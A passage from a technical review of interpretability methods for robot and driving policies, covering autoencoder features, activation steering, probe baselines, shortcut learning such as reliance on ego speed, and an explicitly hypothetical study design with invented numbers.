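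The researchers labeled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand for each of two datasets, then trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier used four measurements: how many episodes activated the feature, how often it switched on within an episode, how strongly it responded, and how long it stayed active.

| Model and robot data | General features | Memorised features | Share memorised |
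|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated LIBERO-Goal tasks | 42 | 9,347 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, simulated LIBERO tasks | 188 | 6,987 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, real-world DROID recordings | 719 | 5,930 | 89.2% |

The share of general features was higher for DROID, whose 2,000 sampled episodes covered 1,545 tasks, than for LIBERO, which covered only 40 tasks. This comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers because the classifier misses some general features. For example, it labelled as memorised a DROID feature that was active when the robot grasped a lid. That feature responded in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contained the word "lid", across metal, glass, paper and plastic lids. The classifier missed it because few episodes involved lids and the feature switched on only once in each.

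The clearest general features marked stages of manipulation. In the LIBERO version of π0.5, feature 1129 was active when the robot grasped or placed an object, feature 1902 while it carried one, and feature 128 when the hand was above the target before a grasp. A DROID feature responded to pinching thin objects such as plate edges and towels. These features resemble the grasp state that a perception stage would supply, but none of them gives an object's coordinates.

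Swann and colleagues then added a multiple of a feature's direction to every token in layer 5 of the backbone. With feature 128, the simulated robot moved to the target in each of three tasks and hovered above it without picking it up. With feature 1902, the robot skipped the grasp in three tasks and went straight to where the object belonged, once pushing a basket out of the way.

These results reach the grade "used" because the behaviour matched the meaning the researchers had assigned from recordings. The variable is a stage of the task, "hand above the object" or "carrying", and the test ran only in simulation. The robot hovered over different targets in different tasks, so each object's location must have come from elsewhere in the network. The evidence is limited to a few examples of two features, and many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects. Adding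 memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in a fixed direction and sometimes seemed to make it replay a memorised behaviour.

### Removing and amplifying features

Jin and colleagues selected features differently, by finding moments when the hand's path changed, grouping similar moments such as approaching, grasping and releasing, and ranking features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. They then set one feature at a time to zero in simulation.

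In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one of the top five features lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing a random feature left it at 68.7%. But removing features chosen for one task lowered success on other tasks almost as much. These features may support movements that many tasks share, and a lower success rate is not enough to identify what each one represents.

Removing a single feature from the π0.5 backbone lowered success by less than 3 percentage points, while removing one of the top three features in the action expert usually lowered it from 96.4% to nearly zero. Different interventions may explain why the backbone result seems to conflict with Swann and colleagues' steering. Swann and colleagues added a feature's direction to every token, whether or not the feature was active there. Jin and colleagues removed only one feature's contribution, leaving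 other active features that could compensate.

The dictionaries themselves also miss things that matter. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet success fell to zero when its output replaced the original activations. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in their interventions by adding only the difference that an edit made:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

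where h is the original activations, z and z′ are the features before and after the edit, and Dec turns features back into activations. But anything the autoencoder failed to capture remains invisible in a search through its features, however well the intervention preserves it.

Amplifying a feature could change a movement without making the task fail. Making feature 846 in the π0.5 action expert 1.5 times as strong raised the highest point of a bowl by 7.2 cm on average, and all 20 attempts succeeded. In another task, feature 948 raised it by 6.1 cm, and all 30 attempts succeeded. Jin and colleagues had picked feature 948 at random, so a feature can have a useful effect without being linked to a recognisable event. Both features affect how high the hand goes, but they may not represent the height of the bowl.

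Jin and colleagues also changed features in a policy controlling a real robot arm, which was told to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features in the action expert's last layer left the hand further from the chips named in the instruction. The features therefore affected whether the robot followed the instruction, but the team could not reliably control which colour it approached. Interventions in earlier layers gave noisier results.

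Other work has steered simpler properties of movement. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used linear probes to read and control action-related features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* identifies directions inside π0 and OpenVLA related to how fast and which way the robot moves, by comparing them with the models' vocabulary. Activating these directions changed behaviour in simulation and on a physical UR5 arm.

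These real-robot results are evidence that VLAs use internal variables related to movement, but they do not show whether VLAs also use internal variables for object geometry. To test this, a researcher could shift the decoded position of the red chips 5 cm to the side and measure whether the hand's reach shifted by the same amount. The decoded position of the yellow chips should stay the same, and so should the robot's choice between the red and yellow chips.

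## Checking where the representation came from

A probe can find lane or object information that came from the pretrained backbone or auxiliary supervision rather than from action training. The policy may also leave that information unused and act on something else, such as the car's current speed. A researcher can check for these possibilities by probing the backbone before policy training, retraining without the auxiliary supervision, and changing the scene or the suspected shortcut to see which one changes the action.

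### Geometry in frozen image models

Image models that have never controlled a car or a robot encode a good deal of geometry. In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, Shkolnikov (2026) fitted linear probes to fourteen such models with frozen weights. The probes predicted the rotation of household objects with an R² of about 0.70, and no model did significantly better than another. For the camera's focal length, R² was between 0.81 and 0.94. On hand photos, the best probe predicted finger joint angles with an average error of 6.1 degrees. The rotation result comes from 900 video frames of 21 objects, so the predictions may depend partly on which object is shown and how it usually lies.

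The baseline depends on the choice of backbone. On the hand photos, five models trained with self-supervision or with image captions reached an R² of about 0.55, while two networks trained only to classify ImageNet photos reached 0.38 and 0.41. The baseline also depends on how the probe combines the image patches. For head pose, Shkolnikov raised DINOv2's R² from 0.53 to 0.89 by replacing a plain average over patches with a learned weighting. If a researcher averaged the patches of the original backbone but used a learned weighting for the trained policy, the policy would seem to have learned geometry that the original backbone already encoded.

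Frozen models also provide something close to keypoints. The model in *DINOv3* (2025) correctly matched 64.4% of points between views of the same object, and 58.7% of corresponding parts between different objects of the same kind. Its predecessor, DINOv2, is less consistent. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) shows that DINOv2's matches drift across an object as the viewpoint changes.

Driving experiments suggest that much of what a planner needs is in the backbone from the start, though they measure driving performance rather than probe error. In *DA-WAM* (2026), freezing the backbone lowered the NAVSIM scores of three versions of a planner by 1.9 to 2.6 points out of 100. A fourth version lost 6.4 points, but it also used a different batch size. *ReDrive* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 85.7 points for a frozen backbone and 89.2 for a trainable one. But on Waymo data, *FROST-Drive*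 (2026) found that the image encoder of a 14-billion-parameter vision-language model worked better frozen than fine-tuned.

If the backbone stayed frozen, any lane or vehicle information a probe finds in it came from pretraining. If driving training adjusted the backbone, a gain of a few points could reflect better lane information or something unrelated. Distinguishing these requires fitting probes both before and after training. *Orbis 2* (2026) is a good template for this comparison. It trains an identical depth decoder on each of several frozen backbones, tests on separate drives, and marks which backbones had already been trained on depth labels.

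### Targets that ask for lanes and boxes

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) introduced UniAD, a planner with one module that detects and tracks road users and another that outlines lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area. Training begins with these two modules, so a probe that finds lanes in UniAD mostly confirms that the supervised lane training worked.

Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without such targets in *TransFuser*. Their network drives in the CARLA simulator with cameras and a laser scanner, and learns to copy the path of a rule-based driver. It also learns to predict depth, segment the camera image, draw a map of the road from above, and detect vehicles. The researchers retrained the network without each of these extra targets in turn, and then without any of them. The driving score is the share of the route completed,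 reduced by penalties for collisions and red-light violations.

| Extra targets during training | Driving score | Route completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four, best of three training runs | 56.7 | 92.3 |
| All four, worst of three training runs | 49.5 | 90.7 |
| All except depth | 56.2 | 91.8 |
| All except image segmentation | 53.8 | 88.4 |
| All except the map | 51.0 | 89.5 |
| All except vehicle detection | 53.4 | 88.5 |
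| None | 44.3 | 78.2 |

Dropping any single target left the score within the range of ordinary training runs. Dropping all four lowered it below that range, but this was tested in only one training run. The targets overlap, which may explain the pattern. Both the map and the segmentation label lane markings, and both the segmentation and the detector's labels include vehicles, so the network still gets lane and vehicle labels when one target is removed. To support a claim about lanes, a researcher would have to remove the map and the segmentation together.

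The version without extra targets still completed 78% of its routes, so it must have extracted a fair amount about the road from path labels and an image backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Chitta and colleagues did not report a probe of this version. A probe would be better evidence of whether it represents lanes than the driving score is.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the reverse experiment, training a camera planner only on the human driver's path and then adding a map target. Both versions started from the same map-trained weights. With the map target, the share of planned paths that hit the edge of the road fell from 3.71% to 2.60%, but the average distance from the driver's path rose from 0.52 to 0.96 m. Copying paths evidently hadn't taught the planner all it could learn about road edges, and learning more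 about them from the map did not help it copy the driver's path.

Perception labels can also influence training in less obvious ways. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) uses no manual 3D annotation, but it still trains with the output of a two-dimensional object detector. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its backbone to reproduce the features of several frozen vision models and then discards those models. Inspecting the finished network would not reveal either source, so the researcher needs the full training history.

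### Policies that act on something else

If a driving network's training images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network can learn to predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with this imagined case, then produces it in five simple control tasks and video games. In these tests, the policy received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. Experts tend to repeat their actions, so the previous action predicts the next one well.

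The policies with the extra information predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. But when they played, they either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without that information or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that could see the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the ordinary policy but scored worse when playing.

de Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not. On the road it covered about half the distance, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this specific habit of repeating the previous action the copycat problem.

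A probe could probably find the ball in the Pong policy that copies the symbol, since both are on the screen. To find out which information should drive the action, de Haan and colleagues compressed each frame into 30 numbers, trained one policy to work with random subsets of them, and tested which subsets scored best in play. When they then replaced the numbers excluded by this search, the symbol changed but the ball and paddles stayed the same. When they instead replaced an equally large random selection, the ball and paddles changed too.

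### Planning from speed alone

For driving, the most striking shortcut results come from nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers often score planners on it by comparing the planned path with the human driver's path over the next three seconds. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network with no camera or laser input. The network received 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a camera planner that also outputs a map and detected objects, and 1.03 m for UniAD. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819.

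The inputs contained part of the answer, since the command came from where the driver went in the following three seconds, as is standard on this benchmark. Li and colleagues also objected to the past positions, because a human had produced them. They removed these positions and compared a model given only the remaining inputs, which they call ego status, with UniAD and VAD.

| Planner | Distance from driver's path (m) | Collisions (%) | Hits road edge (%) |
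|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on straight at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego status only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| The same VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| The same VAD, speed input halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |

When VAD received blank images, its scores for detecting objects and drawing the map fell to zero, but its planned path moved only 9 cm further from the driver's on average. Halving the speed input moved the path by almost 3 m. VAD therefore represents lanes and vehicles explicitly but relies on them very little for much of its planning. It still uses them to some extent, since blank images raised its collisions and its contacts with the road edge by half or more.

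A policy can also use the scene but depend on the wrong parts of it. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people per scene to mark every road user in Waymo recordings that might influence the driver. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average 13% of them did. The researchers then deleted the others and reran motion forecasting models, which receive tracked objects and a map instead of images.

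Deleting irrelevant road users should not have changed the forecasts, but it changed a typical scene's error by 25% to 38% of the model's usual error. That figure counts decreases in error as well as increases, and the average error rose by less than 8% for every model. Deleting the relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 m on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 m, so the models do distinguish the two groups, though imperfectly. Roelofs and colleagues also found that some forecasts broke the road rules after the irrelevant vehicles were deleted, and they suspect that the models had been inferring the drivable area from traffic. Jeon and colleagues' models, which drove worse on empty roads, may have been doing the same.

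### Small models and easy benchmarks

These failures may partly reflect small models and undemanding tests. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy", and about 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed is usually correct. The test is also open-loop, meaning that the planner's output never moves the car, so every speed reading reflects a competent human's decisions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that open-loop scores can hide failures that appear once a planner's mistakes affect its later inputs.

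In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the car, so a policy that copies its own speed should drive badly. Chitta and colleagues saw this in CARLA, where adding the car's speed to TransFuser's inputs lowered its driving score from 56.7 to 45.4. Closed-loop testing penalized the shortcut but did not stop the network from learning it. Even without the speed input, the car tended to stay put after stopping, and the researchers had to add a rule that made it creep forward.

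More training data reduces reliance on some shortcuts. Roelofs and colleagues found that models trained on more scenes reacted less to irrelevant vehicles, probably because accidental patterns are less likely to hold in a larger sample. But adding more of the same data does not remove a shortcut that always works in that data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a policy that could solve its imitation task exactly by copying one of its inputs. It also lists recent failures in large robot models, including policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

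Newer driving results suggest that current planners use their cameras. Unfreezing the backbone changed the NAVSIM scores, which would hardly have happened if the planners ignored the image. Gagvani and colleagues' planner receives the car's past motion, yet it changed its plan when an edit turned a green light red. NAVSIM provides only partial evidence, because other road users follow the recording whatever the planner does. No closed-loop study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the decisive comparison of blanking the cameras in one run and altering the speed in another. A network can also use the image but respond to the wrong cue in it, as when Motzkus and Bernhard's car-ahead feature influenced a traffic-light score.

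### A worked study of lane offset

The following design applies all three controls to the claim that a network trained to steer represents the position of its lane. All the numbers are invented.

A researcher takes an image backbone pretrained without lane, depth or map labels and trains it in a simulator to output only steering. The network receives single camera frames without speed or past steering, so it can't use the copycat shortcut of predicting steering from earlier steering. The simulator varies lane width independently of road type, and varies the car's angle so that lane offset and correct steering are uncorrelated in the frames used for probing. Otherwise, a probe for offset might just read the steering command. The researcher then fits the same linear probe to four sources and tests it in a new town.

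| What the probe reads | Error in lane offset (m) | Error in lane width (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Untrained network | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Pretrained backbone, before driving | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Driving-trained network | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The pretrained backbone accounts for 0.18 m of the 0.20 m improvement between the untrained and the driving-trained network, and driving training accounts for only 0.02 m. A researcher who compared only those two networks would attribute the whole improvement to driving training. Even the 0.02 m may be noise, and the researcher could not claim any gain from driving training if five repeats of it gave errors between 0.08 and 0.13 m.

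The small gain doesn't show that learning to drive can't produce a lane variable, because pretraining had left little to improve. The researcher should also train the network to steer from random weights. An error of 0.11 m would mean steering labels are enough on their own, while 0.25 m would mean the accurate offset depends on pretraining. Testing with rain, darkness and worn paint would be harder and leave more room for training on steering to help. Another run should continue the backbone's original training on the same driving images without steering labels, because seeing roads might be enough to produce a gain.

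Lane width, by contrast, became harder to read from the network after driving training, as one would expect if the network kept the lane offset it needed for steering while information about width faded. Given these errors, the driving-trained network locates the lane's centre well but its two lines less well, so it would be fair to say that it represents lane offset, but not that it contains a lane detector.

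To find out whether the steering depends on the offset, the researcher pushes the activations h along the probe's weight vector w:

h′ = h + δ w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This raises the decoded offset by exactly δ, because w · h′ = w · h + δ. With δ = 0.3 m, the network should steer as though the lane's centre were 30 cm further to the left. The simulator provides the yardstick: actually moving the car 30 cm to the right turns the steering by, say, 2.0 degrees to the left.

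The control pushes the activations along 100 random directions, each scaled to the same length as the original push, δ/‖w‖. Purely random directions may be too weak a control, since later layers may ignore changes that never occur in real images. A stricter control uses the difference in activations between two frames with the same lane offset, scaled to the same length. If the push along w turns the steering 1.6 degrees to the left and the largest change from any control is 0.4 degrees, the network uses something closely tied to lane offset. If the controls often reach 1.5 degrees, the result shows only that large disturbances affect steering.

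The researcher should also push in the opposite direction and by smaller amounts, and check that the steering changes accordingly. In a final run, the car drives with the push left on. As 1.6 is 80% of 2.0, the car should settle about 24 cm left of the centre instead of leaving the road. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) counts lane departures and collisions in closed-loop driving, and the same counts would show whether the push had harmed the policy in other ways.

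The main combinations of results would support different conclusions:

| Offset probe before and after driving training | Push along the offset direction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate both times | Steering changes as predicted | The policy uses a lane variable that it largely inherited |
| Accurate both times | No more effect than the controls | The backbone encodes the offset, but there is no sign that the policy steers by this direction |
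| Accurate only after | Steering changes as predicted | Driving training made the offset explicit, and the policy uses it |
| Accurate only after | No more effect than the controls | Driving training made the offset readable, perhaps as a by-product |
| Inaccurate both times, though the car steers well | Not worth testing | The policy uses another cue or a format that a linear probe misses |

The invented results fall in the first row. In the third row, the representation counts as learned from action training only if the driving stage had no auxiliary targets and the run trained on the same images without steering labels did not produce the same gain.

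### The same study for a mug's handle

For a robot policy, the probe predicts the position of a keypoint, such as the middle of a mug's handle, instead of the offset. The researcher compares the same four sources and places the arm and the mug independently, so that the probe can't infer the handle's position from the gripper's. The pretrained backbone will be a hard baseline to beat, because frozen models already match points across views well.

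The mug's rotation about its upright axis plays the role that lane width plays in driving, because it matters for hanging a mug on a rack but not for lifting it by the rim. Training the same backbone on each task would show whether the policy keeps only what its task requires. For the intervention, the researcher shifts the decoded handle position 3 cm to the right and measures where the gripper closes. In the hanging task, the gripper should close about 3 cm further right. Pushing the activations equally far in the control directions should still leave it closing near the real handle.
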